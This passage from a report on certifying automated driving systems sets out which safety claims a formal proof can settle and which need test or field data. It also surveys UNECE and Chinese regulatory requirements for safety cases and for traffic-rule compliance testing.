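| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In the verifier's model, the car can always stop in time | Formal proof |
| The car can brake at 6 m/s² | Brake tests in all permitted weather |
| The vehicle ahead can't brake harder than 12 m/s² | Measurements of real vehicles |
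| The sensors detect the vehicle ahead | Statistics from test drives |
| The program carries out the calculation in the proof | Code verification or review |
| A late verdict triggers the fallback | Analysis and tests of the timer |

The proof settles the first claim for as long as the model and the specification stay the same. The other five need a different kind of work, some of which has to be repeated as the car ages and its software changes. Writing them down shows an assessor where to look, whereas a proof on its own can easily give the impression that all six claims have been settled.

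### What regulators ask for

Safety cases are becoming a legal requirement. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a draft United Nations rule that would require manufacturers to submit claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on fixed tests with a pass mark. Countries adopted the global rule in June 2026. A related UN regulation on vehicle approval is still pending, and a United Nations (2026) notice gives governments six months to object.

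China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers cars and goods vehicles that drive themselves under certain conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* summarises its main requirements. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, and it must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre when it can't continue. Compliance requires a review of the company's safety management, an audit of its safety file, and third-party tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) adds that companies must complete such tests before they deploy the system.

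None of these accounts mentions formal proof as a requirement. *自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？*, a post by the motoring blogger 车市新探 (2026), gives the most detailed list of what belongs in the safety file, though a blog post deserves some caution as a source. The list includes hazard analysis, operating limits, responses to faults and test data. A proof could support several of these items, most directly the minimum-risk manoeuvre, which is close to what Pek and Althoff's method verifies.

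The comparison with a human driver is harder to settle with a proof, because it depends on how often things go wrong in real traffic. A proof shows that certain things can't go wrong if its assumptions hold. The remaining accidents happen when those assumptions fail, and only driving data can show whether they are rarer than a careful person's accidents. Ferrando argues that certification should also accept evidence that monitors collect while a system is running. Such records may be the best evidence available for the assumptions about other drivers and perception.

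Traffic law could also bring formal rules into use. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, describes a draft revision of China's road traffic law under which an automated car would have to pass a test of its compliance with traffic rules before it could be sold. If the car broke a rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible unless it proved that the automated system was not to blame. A draft standard for the compliance test went out for public comment in September 2026. Temporal-logic formulas would suit such a test because a program can check thousands of recorded drives against them, but someone would first have to make sure that each formula means the same as the law.
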